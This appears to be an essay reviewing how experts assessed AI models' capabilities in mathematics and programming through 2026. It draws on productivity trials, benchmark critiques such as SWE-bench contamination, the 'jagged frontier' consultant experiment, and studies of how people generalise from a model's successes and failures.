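The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. During the attempt, Claude raised the minimum share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

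Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". This was a defensible description of the new paper, because a proof about two-thirds of the zeros does not settle the rest. Anyone who took it as a hint about the future was proved wrong a little over three months later.

In September OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* noted that this was only the second of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems to be solved.

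On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once, from a model it had given about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed them four days later. About 63% of the results were full solutions, so the model had fully solved roughly 6% of the problems attempted. Another 27% settled special cases. On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. OpenAI supplied a complete Lean proof for 42% of the results. By the time of the analysis, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for research mathematics.

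One of the 372 results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient method can find even a good approximate answer. Aaronson, who had compared GPT-4 with a middling undergraduate in 2023, is married to Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. Aaronson (2026) published her first impressions in *The Mathocalypse*. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and said the proof relied on a completely new and bizarre construction, "some alien craziness", where she had expected a more natural one.

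Her comments bear on Tao's remark in March that the models were less useful as a source of deep original ideas. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a relevant reaction from the mathematician Roman Sauer, who recognised a favourite technique of his own, from two recent papers, in the solutions to two very different problems and called the solutions "deeply creative". Sauer's example shows a model combining known methods in ways their inventor hadn't thought of, which is close to what Tao had described. Moshkovitz's example looks more like a new idea. By October, at least, it was no longer safe to say that models could only rearrange existing work.

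In the same collection, Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". This hypothesis is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, in which the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. People chose whether to send in a reaction, so the collection is not a survey. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that human experts had worked through the proof, unlike the proofs of other recent AI results.

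A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with internal Claude models and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimated that this was more Lean code than people had ever written. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge said versions in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

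No person could check that by reading, so the Lean community did it by machine within a day. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

1. The formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same result.
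3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these programs come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

The community declared "full confidence" in the proof.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put these results in historical context. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year saw four. djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, since a computer can search for a single case that breaks a general rule. Among the top 300 problems,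 counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. OpenAI's October release had a similar share, 78 out of 372.

### Accurate descriptions and slow forecasts

The early descriptions have held up well. In 2023, Frieder and colleagues, Davis and Aaronson, and Tao all found that the models made serious mistakes confidently, could recall facts and definitions, and were sometimes surprisingly good. They published their problems or explained what they had tried. Later developments don't change the quality of the answers they reported, such as ChatGPT's poor answer about compact sets.

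The weaker claims were about future progress, and many of them were implied rather than stated. Frieder and colleagues wrote that the models were "not yet" ready to produce good proofs consistently, and gave no timetable. Neither did Davis and Aaronson. Litt's estimate in January 2026 described the models of the day, and went out of date faster than most people would have expected. The clearest sign that mathematicians expected slower progress is how shocked many of them were in October.

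Tao did better than the others. His June 2023 forecast was close on both the year and the conditions. By 2026 the models could search the literature, and Lean had made it possible to trust a proof that nobody had read. The Riemann proof is a good example of the collaboration Tao had in mind, since Alpöge guided Claude for months, according to the account Torres summarises.

The word "co-author" fits other results less well. Most of OpenAI's October proofs came from a single prompt, which leaves little for a human co-author to do. In other cases, nobody can separate the human contribution from the AI's. Epoch AI counts an open problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI, and it excluded one solution because its human authors could not tell where their own reasoning ended and the AI's began. Tao's more recent estimates were, if anything, too cautious. He still called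 the models assistants in March 2026. In a July talk described in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, he asked his audience to assume that AI would soon handle a reasonable share of mathematical tasks, and he was more concerned with whether people would understand the proofs.

His 2023 forecast also covered "many other fields", where it is harder to defend. Lawyers have no equivalent of Lean to verify a brief, and in newer legal tests models still concede points that their client could have won.

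## How programmers judged the models

Programmers can check a model's code by running it, which is faster than any way a lawyer can check a brief. Running code is a weaker check than verifying a proof in Lean, because a program can work on every case someone tries and still fail on another. Programmers disagreed about the early models as sharply as people in other professions did.

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT came out, the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow banned answers written with it. The January 2023 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, carried an essay by Matt Welsh called "The End of Programming".

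### The ban and the essay

Stack Overflow's moderators wrote that ChatGPT's average rate of correct answers was "too low" and that posting its answers did substantial harm to people looking for help, according to VICE's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*. Their main complaint, which Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT* reprints, was that the wrong answers "typically look like they might be good" and were very easy to produce. Someone who knew the subject then had to read each one closely to find the mistake. A programmer who gets bad code from ChatGPT in private can run it and throw it away, but on a public site the same code wastes the time of people who find it later.

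The moderators described the ban as temporary and threatened to sanction people who ignored it. *Unraveling the Impact*, a study of data from Stack Overflow and the discussion site Reddit, found that Stack Overflow's users wrote their answers differently after the ban. The researchers analysed wording and votes, which don't directly show whether the answers became more accurate.

Welsh had taught computer science at Harvard and led engineering teams at Google and Apple. When he wrote the essay, he ran a startup building AI tools for software teams, so he had a commercial interest in the subject. Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* reports that he described programmers as dinosaurs waiting for the meteor. He made two separate predictions. The first was that AI would write whatever ordinary programs people still needed. The second, much bolder, was that most programs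 would disappear because companies would train a model to do a job instead of writing software for it. He wrote that he would be amazed if universities still built computer science around algorithms and data structures in 30 years, or even 10.

He gave his reasons more bluntly in *Large language models and the end of programming* (2023), the slides for a talk that May. He argued that people are bad at writing, maintaining and understanding programs, and that fifty years of research on programming languages had not helped. His evidence about AI was mostly how fast it was improving, such as the leap between two versions of an image generator 15 months apart. He offered no test of how well a model could program.

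The moderators were describing one month's answers and Welsh was forecasting the next few decades, so both could have been right. Neither had measured whether working programmers got more done with a model. Researchers had already begun to measure this with Copilot, GitHub's tool that suggests code as a programmer types.

### Trials of Copilot

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues reported the most quoted result in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). In May and June 2022 they recruited 95 freelance programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan, and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that read a text request for a file and returned the right reply, without handling real network traffic. Participants could see the twelve automated tests their code had to pass, and earned between $20 and $160 depending on how fast they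 finished.

Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it:

1 − 71.17 / 160.89 = 55.8% less time

The range of plausible values was wide, from 21% to 89%. Peng and colleagues pointed out that they had tested one standard task, whereas professionals work together on large projects, and that they had not examined code quality. Three of the four worked for Microsoft or for GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The task probably also favored Copilot, because its model had learned from public code, and thousands of programmers have published simple web servers.

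Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022), in *Expectation vs. Experience*, found much less. They gave 24 people, all but one of them students, short Python exercises such as deleting two columns from a data file or plotting sales figures. Each person did one exercise with Copilot and a different one with an ordinary tool that completes single words. Nineteen of the 24 preferred Copilot. On average, participants finished about a minute sooner with Copilot (9:18 against 10:23), a difference well within chance. That average leaves out the exercises people failed to finish in 20 minutes, five with Copilot and two without. In three of the five, the participant ran out of time trying to repair faulty code from Copilot.

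This study was too small to rule out a real speed-up. On the easiest exercise, people with Copilot took from 1 minute 18 seconds to over 20 minutes. The more useful finding is that people liked the tool without being measurably faster. Half said its code was hard to understand and change. More experienced programmers seem to have had less trouble with this. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), which had only one undergraduate among its participants, did not find the same difficulty.

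Google later ran a trial closer to professional work, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024). The company gave 96 of its engineers a complex task of the kind they do at work. Those with AI features took about 21% less time, again with a wide margin of error. Paradis and colleagues warned against assuming the figure would apply to other tools or later dates.

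### Experienced developers in their own code

The researchers chose the tasks in all these trials, but METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, let programmers bring their own. For METR's study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. They had worked on their project for five years on average, and the average project had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

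The trial ran from February to June 2025 in this order:

1. Each developer listed real jobs that their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours.
2. For each job, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that job. If so, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
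4. The developer did the job, usually with the screen recorded, and sent the result through the project's normal review.
5. The developer reported the time spent before and after review.
6. At the end of the study, each developer estimated how much AI had changed their speed.

Fixing the jobs before the coin flip matters because AI can inflate other measures of output. A model may write longer code that does the same thing, which would look like higher productivity to anyone counting lines. Becker and colleagues measured time instead:

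change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Across 246 jobs, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, that means 119 minutes with it. Their forecasts had implied 76 minutes, and after the study they still believed it had taken them about 80. Economists and machine-learning researchers who saw the study's design beforehand were even further off, predicting 61 or 62 minutes.

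Becker and colleagues estimated a slowdown of 19%, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%, so its direction is fairly well supported but its size is uncertain. The simple averages differed by 34%, but random assignment had put slightly harder jobs in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate adjusts for this.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They also said that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge of a project that they had built up over years. The slowdown was larger on jobs they knew well, where they already knew what to change and an assistant that had to learn the project afresh each time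 had little to offer.

It is less clear why they misjudged their speed. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, which may well have made it feel faster. Peng's freelancers, by contrast, had underestimated their gain, guessing about 35% when the trial measured 56%. Programmers can run their code to see whether it works, but they can't check how long it would have taken to write without help.

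Becker and colleagues warned that their result did not apply to small new projects or to unfamiliar code, and that better tools might reverse it even for the same people. METR (2025) later cited the study as one that readers could overgeneralise. Its staff were especially concerned about this because METR had recently published research showing that AI systems could do tasks that take people an hour or two.

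### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were moving to agents, which are models that work through a job by themselves, editing files and running commands. The trial had 57 developers, including 10 from the first, and over 800 jobs. METR (2026) explained in February why it did not trust the results.

Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some jobs for the same reason. One developer avoided any job that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the jobs he or she was randomly assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI on some jobs. Developers who ran an agent on one job while working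 on another could not easily tell how long either had taken.

In the raw figures, AI now seemed to save time. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with it, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that developers expected AI to help most.

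That reasoning depends on developers knowing where AI helps them, and in the first trial they had expected AI to speed them up when it actually slowed them down. METR acknowledged that such self-reports can be quite unreliable, and described its data as only very weak evidence for the size of the gain. The refusals are still some evidence, because a developer who turns down paid work to avoid programming without AI probably does prefer working with it, even if they are wrong about the time saved.

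| Trial | People | Work | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaithilingam and colleagues, 2022 | 24, nearly all students | Short Python exercises | About 10% less, within chance |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 95 freelancers | One toy web server | 56% less |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | 96 Google engineers | One complex task set by the researchers | About 21% less |
| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | 16 open-source developers | Their own jobs in their own projects | 19% more |
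| METR, 2026 | 57 open-source developers | Their own jobs, with many held back | 4% to 18% less, within chance |

The tools improved over these years while the work became more realistic, so the table cannot separate the two effects.

### Passing the tests and merging the change

Companies that build models used a simpler measure, the share of programming problems a model could solve alone. For about 18 months the standard test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of each problem and the unfixed code. It writes a fix without seeing the tests and scores a point if the fix passes all of them. OpenAI made the set in August 2024 by having software engineers remove unfair problems from an earlier version.

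In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. The best score had reached 80.9%. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved reliably and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests called a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, were faulty, which would limit a model that did not already know the answers to a score of about 84%.

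The second fault pushed scores up. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of them from memory. Its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model referred to a later release of the software, in which the required feature had appeared. Late gains on the test could therefore reflect memory as much as skill. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later reported that models' pass rate on that test's public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months.

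Code can pass a sound test and still not be wanted. The maintainers of an open-source project review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the shared code. In March 2026 METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 changes by AI models, nearly all of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. To see how strict the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know which changes were written by AI.

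The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, a sign that expert review is noisy. METR therefore scored the models relative to that figure, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 34 / 68 = 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have refused about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. They refused some for style, but others because the code broke something else or did not fix the problem. METR cautioned that the models had one attempt each, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after comments. The newest model in the study dated from September 2025.

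*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether maintainers would merge a model's code, built by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote problems from their own projects and set out what they would require before merging a solution, each spending over 40 hours per task. A solution that fails any requirement marked as a blocker scores zero. Other requirements, such as readability, only add to the score. Automated tests check some requirements, and a language model judges the more subjective ones.

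One task shows how the standard differs from testing whether the code works. The model had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. A user would see the same text, but if a programmer later changed where the function sends warnings, each of these messages would split in two, so the maintainer had made this a blocker. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, 13.4%.

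On 27 October Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. Cognition concluded that software engineering by agents remains "far from solved", because models still have trouble inferring what the user wants and respecting unwritten constraints. METR's developers had made the same complaint in 2025.

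The share of solutions a maintainer would merge is at least as high as the score and probably higher, because a solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. Lu and colleagues reported no score for human programmers, and METR's maintainers had refused a third of the human work they saw. Cognition also sells a coding agent, though its tasks stay private, which makes it less likely that models had seen the answers.

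### Why companies still employ engineers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that scores like these matter less for jobs than most people suppose. They divide the work into deciding what to build, coding it, and delivering something a team can take responsibility for. Agents now do much of the coding, but earlier studies found that developers spend only 9% to 61% of their time on code, so speeding it up leaves much of the job unchanged.

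Their best evidence comes from a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub. Those who used agents wrote about eight times as many lines of code but published only 30% more releases. Something other than writing code was evidently limiting how much they released, although counting releases doesn't show whether each one contained more.

Their evidence on layoffs is weaker. They note that New York State asks companies to declare when AI contributed to a mass layoff, and that by late May 2026 only one had, for 46 workers out of about 25,000. But they also write that AI reduces employment mainly through slower hiring, and a company that stops hiring files no layoff notice. A more useful figure comes from Federal Reserve economists, who estimate that the number of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. That fits their claim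 that AI has not replaced engineers, but it is also a substantial effect after only a few years.

The "won't" in their title is a forecast that depends on people continuing to understand and approve what they ship. Narayanan and Kapoor say society can choose to require this through law and professional norms, even if models become reliable enough to make it unnecessary. In November 2026 the Lean community could accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read, because the statement to be proved was precise. Most software, by contrast, has no precise statement of what it should do, and much of an engineer's work is finding that out. If models became good at that too, the only remaining arguments for keeping engineers would be legal and moral.

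### How the early verdicts aged

Stack Overflow's moderators described ChatGPT fairly in 2022 and made no claim about its successors. Programmers have since taken many of their questions to models instead of the site. Narayanan and Kapoor name Stack Overflow among the companies that laid off workers because AI had reduced demand for their product. This shift is consistent with the moderators' judgment, because a person who asks a model directly can try the answer at once and ask again if it fails, which readers of a posted answer could not do.

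The 56% speed-up was a sound result about one small program. It gave little support for claims about professional work in general, and Peng and colleagues had said that more research was needed before extending it that far. Vaithilingam and colleagues found that programmers can prefer a tool that does not make them faster. That finding has held up better, and METR confirmed it three years later with stronger tools, more experienced programmers and real work.

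Welsh was right that AI would write the code, and it happened sooner than his timetable required. Snap's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 65% of the company's new code, and METR estimated that a single agent, Claude Code, wrote about 4% of all GitHub changes. His bolder prediction, that ordinary programs would become obsolete, has not come true so far. Agents write ordinary programs in the same languages as before and in much greater quantity, and maintainers still care whether a person can read the code. Welsh allowed 10 to 30 years for the change, so it's too early to call him wrong.

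METR's finding that AI slowed developers by 19% belongs with the early verdicts, although it came later and from a much better study. It accurately described 16 developers using the tools of early 2025. Within a year, METR itself thought developers were probably faster with AI than its first trial had found. People who still cite the 19% as a fact about AI and programming are generalizing in a way METR warned against.

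## Did they test different tasks?

The conflicting verdicts could all have been accurate. If a model was very good at some tasks and very bad at others, careful and honest experts could have reached opposite conclusions because each tried only a few tasks, and not the same ones.

Different tasks could explain some of the disagreements, because the profession and the model stayed the same while the tasks changed. Two economics professors gave GPT-4 opposite grades on their exams, and GPT-4o did well on Breen's Italian manuscript but badly on Seshat's questions. But the graders and the prompts also changed, so these cases can't show that the tasks caused the different results. An experiment from 2023 held more of the other conditions constant.

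### The consultants' experiment

According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper released in September 2023 and published in a journal in March 2026. They worked with Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm, and 758 of its consultants took part.

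The researchers randomly split the consultants between two assignments. One group had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch in 18 steps, such as dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The other group had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most room to grow, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. Everyone first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and short training in how to prompt it.

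| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe launch: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe launch: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand advice: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand advice: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

GPT-4 made the consultants faster at both tasks. It improved their work on the shoe launch but made them wrong more often in the brand case. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them when a consultant just pasted in the materials.

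Two consultants at the same firm, using the same version of GPT-4, could have reached opposite verdicts on it depending on which task they happened to get. One who had seen only the shoe launch could have been enthusiastic, while a colleague who had seen only the brand case could have written a damning verdict after learning the right answer.

The jagged frontier is the boundary between the tasks a model can do well and those it can't. The researchers call it jagged because it doesn't match how difficult people find the tasks. They designed both assignments to be about equally complex for a consultant, but the assignments fell on opposite sides of it.

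The experiment gives little evidence of how many tasks lie beyond the frontier, because it included only one such task, a brand case that the team had tested and revised several times beforehand until it reliably caused trouble for GPT-4. The consultants' results also reflect both the model's mistakes and people's willingness to accept them.

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs* that no one knew the full range of what models like GPT-4 could do, or the best ways to use them. An expert who tried a dozen tasks in 2023 therefore could not check whether those tasks were typical.

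Models' abilities are still uneven, although the range of tasks they do well has grown a lot. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 review, concluded that models had passed human experts on many tasks with clear limits and checkable answers, but that people were still better in areas such as reliability over long projects. It also listed genuine novelty as a human advantage, but mathematical results that autumn have made this harder to defend.

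### One model, two scores

The choice of tasks can have a large effect on how competent a model seems. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of textbook questions, 75% of drafting tasks, 40% of niche questions that need a source, and 10% of trick questions, which are worded to mislead. *Jagged Intelligence*, an article in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, gives an example of a trick question that asks how many kiwis a boy picked over three days and mentions in passing that five of them were small. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like this made several models do much worse.

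A lecturer and a researcher in the same department test the model. Their *task mix*, the proportions in which different kinds of task appear in a test, is different:

| Kind of task | Model's success rate | Lecturer's mix | Researcher's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook questions | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| Drafts | 75% | 30% | 10% |
| Niche questions with sources | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Trick questions | 10% | 0% | 30% |

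The score that each of them should expect is the success rate on each kind of task, multiplied by that kind's share of the test and added up:

lecturer: 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 75 + 0.1 × 40 + 0 × 10 = 80.5%

researcher: 0.1 × 90 + 0.1 × 75 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 39.5%

The lecturer reports that the model is right four times out of five, the researcher reports that it is wrong most of the time, and both reports are accurate.

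The lecturer and the researcher will also disagree about progress. Suppose a new version raises the success rate on niche questions from 40% to 70% and changes nothing else. The lecturer's score rises by 3 points, to 83.5%, and the researcher's by 15, to 54.5%. If the new version instead answers every textbook question correctly, the lecturer's score rises by 6 points and the researcher's by 1. People who test different things can therefore make different forecasts from accurate records of the same models.

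The experts could settle the argument by publishing a success rate for each kind of task, provided they had tried enough of each. For example, if the researcher ran 20 tests, only two would be textbook questions. A model that gets 90% of textbook questions right would get both right 81% of the time. The other 19% of the time, the researcher would measure a success rate of 50% or lower on textbook questions.

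The example also assumes that the lecturer and the researcher agree on what counts as a success. Real experts often didn't.

### Ten experts and two hundred answers

Early in 2023, Peskoff and Stewart asked ten experts to write questions about their own fields, which included toxicology, linguistics, quantum information, opera and ballroom dancing (*Credible Without Credit*, 2023). Each expert wrote five common questions and five niche ones. The researchers put all 100 questions to ChatGPT and to YouChat, a chatbot built for web search, and each expert rated the answers from 1 to 5.

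The experts found the answers coherent (4.5 on average) and concise (4.2), but their accuracy ratings were more mixed. Of the 200 answers, 111 got one of the two highest accuracy ratings and 38 got one of the two lowest. Seven of the ten experts gave at least one answer the lowest rating. Among the failures, ChatGPT listed the causes of the wrong type of acid imbalance in the blood, and YouChat described the wrong kind of waltz.

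The answers did far worse on sources. Only 11 of ChatGPT's answers and 19 of YouChat's scored above the lowest rating for sourcing. One expert rated a YouChat answer about neuroscience completely accurate, but neither she nor the researchers could find the journal article it cited.

These results support the task explanation in one respect. Most of the answers would have fairly satisfied someone who wanted a quick, correct overview, but someone who needed to trace each claim to a source would have rejected nearly all of them. The experts' recommendations also differed by task. Seven of the ten would recommend the chatbots for general questions about their field, compared with six for Wikipedia. For professional use, three would recommend ChatGPT and none would recommend YouChat.

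Answers to niche questions scored only 0.16 points lower for accuracy than answers to common ones, which counts against the idea that experts disagreed because some asked more specialised questions. This is a weak test, though, because niche questions were not always harder. One asked whether a competitive dancer should seek the opinions of many judges, which most people could answer sensibly. One of the common questions asked for the best version of the opera *Tannhäuser*, which has no agreed answer.

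The experts' comments suggest that they also disagreed because they graded differently. Peskoff and Stewart concluded from the comments that the experts had quite different standards for accuracy, and urged caution about the averages. When asked whether the soprano Maria Callas was American, ChatGPT said no but added that she was born in New York, and the opera expert gave the answer a 1. YouChat said that she was American-born and gave her birthplace as Manhattan, but got only a 2. The geoarchaeologist gave a 4 to answers that were "basic but generally correct". A lower average in one field than in another may therefore not mean that the model knew less about that field.

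### From a few trials to a general verdict

A model's uneven abilities can explain why experts described it differently, but not why so many of them went on to say what it could do in general. Generalising like this is usually reasonable with people, since a student who can solve hard calculus problems can almost certainly add fractions. Mitchell points out in The Yale Review that one skill often predicts similar skills in a person but may not in a model. She adds that exams for people rely on unstated assumptions, such as that the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet.

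In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people apply their expectations about human ability to AI. They collected 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests and had adults recruited online answer them, to measure how hard each question was for people. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults. But it got about a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of difficulty, including those that almost everybody could do.

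Other participants then predicted whether ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, had answered a particular question correctly. They expected ChatGPT to do worse on questions that people find harder, although its results hardly varied with difficulty. After seeing how it had done on one question, they lowered their expectations more if it had failed a question that people find easy, and raised them more if it had correctly answered one that people find hard.

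The reasoning behind this works for human students. Suppose a strong student fails an easy question 2% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time, while on a hard question the figures are 50% and 90%. A teacher who thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak, and who then sees a failure, should revise the chance that the student is strong to:

after an easy question: 2 / (2 + 40) ≈ 5%

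after a hard question: 50 / (50 + 90) ≈ 36%

If a system's failures are unrelated to how hard people find a task, you learn as much from its failure on an easy task as from its failure on a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux call the habit of treating these failures differently *human projection*.

Projection can lead people to trust a model too much as well as too little. In another experiment, participants chose between a person and an AI for two sets of questions. On the easy set, people got 78% right and the AI 66%. On the hard set, people got 23% right and the AI still got 66%. The best choice was to give the easy questions to people and the hard ones to the AI. On ten questions of each kind, that would produce about 14 right answers, against about 13 for the AI alone and 10 for people alone. After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of participants still chose the AI for everything when it had a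 name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box".

A further experiment used real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents answers that were equally useless but differed in how understandable the mistake was. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as advice on baby food, but a person might easily make the first mistake. Trust fell 75% more among parents who saw the less understandable mistakes. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Dewey was highly accurate overall.

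Several of the early verdicts look like projection. The bar exam is hard for people, so Illinois Tech read a great deal into GPT-4's pass. No competent lawyer would invent a court case by accident, so ChatGPT's doing so suggested deep incompetence, although it had recently passed law school exams. Experts might resist projection better than the members of the public in these experiments, or they might be more prone to it because they have a much clearer sense of what counts as elementary.

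Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same step across many more subjects. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 sets, including moral philosophy, law and arithmetic. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They saw a link between chemistry and metabolism, for instance, but none between a television comedy and arithmetic.

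Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. The researchers trained a small language model on the judgements to predict when people would change their minds, and the predicted chance was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. An expert who happened to see an early mistake would therefore tend to be more confident in a general verdict than one who saw a success.

Generalising can even make a better model look worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Users learn to ask the weaker model only for arithmetic, so it is always right. They assume the stronger one can do all mathematics, and if they ask it about all three subjects equally often, it is wrong a third of the time.

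The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing what each could do with what people would expect after seeing one answer. For users willing to rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For users who needed to be 99% sure, it matched them worst, at 0.379. The researchers concluded that large models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high. The effect was small, since the highest score in that setting was only 0.392, and the expectations came from the trained model's predictions of human judgements, not directly from people.

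### Judging by the best or the worst performance

An expert who knows that a model does well on some tasks and badly on others still has to decide which results to emphasise, since demonstrations of its successes and its failures can both be accurate. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander described a regular cycle in which someone releases a new AI and shows it doing amazing things, and then a critic shows it failing at trivial ones and argues that those tasks require true intelligence.

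Arkoudas (2023), for example, based his verdict in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* on the model's failures. He gave it 21 varied reasoning problems and analysed its answers in detail. He called its improvement over GPT-3.5 impressive, but stated his judgement in the title without qualification.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Generative Chatbots AIn’t Experts*, defend this approach. They quote Shlomi Sher, who advised people in 2023 to ignore the most complex things a system can do and "focus on the simplest things it can't do". They argue that human expertise builds up in stages. A pianist learns notes, then chords, then pieces, so it would be surprising to meet one who could play a sonata but not a simple chord. Similarly, it would be hard to understand diabetes without knowing what insulin is. ChatGPT failed at basics that true experts in a field rarely get wrong.

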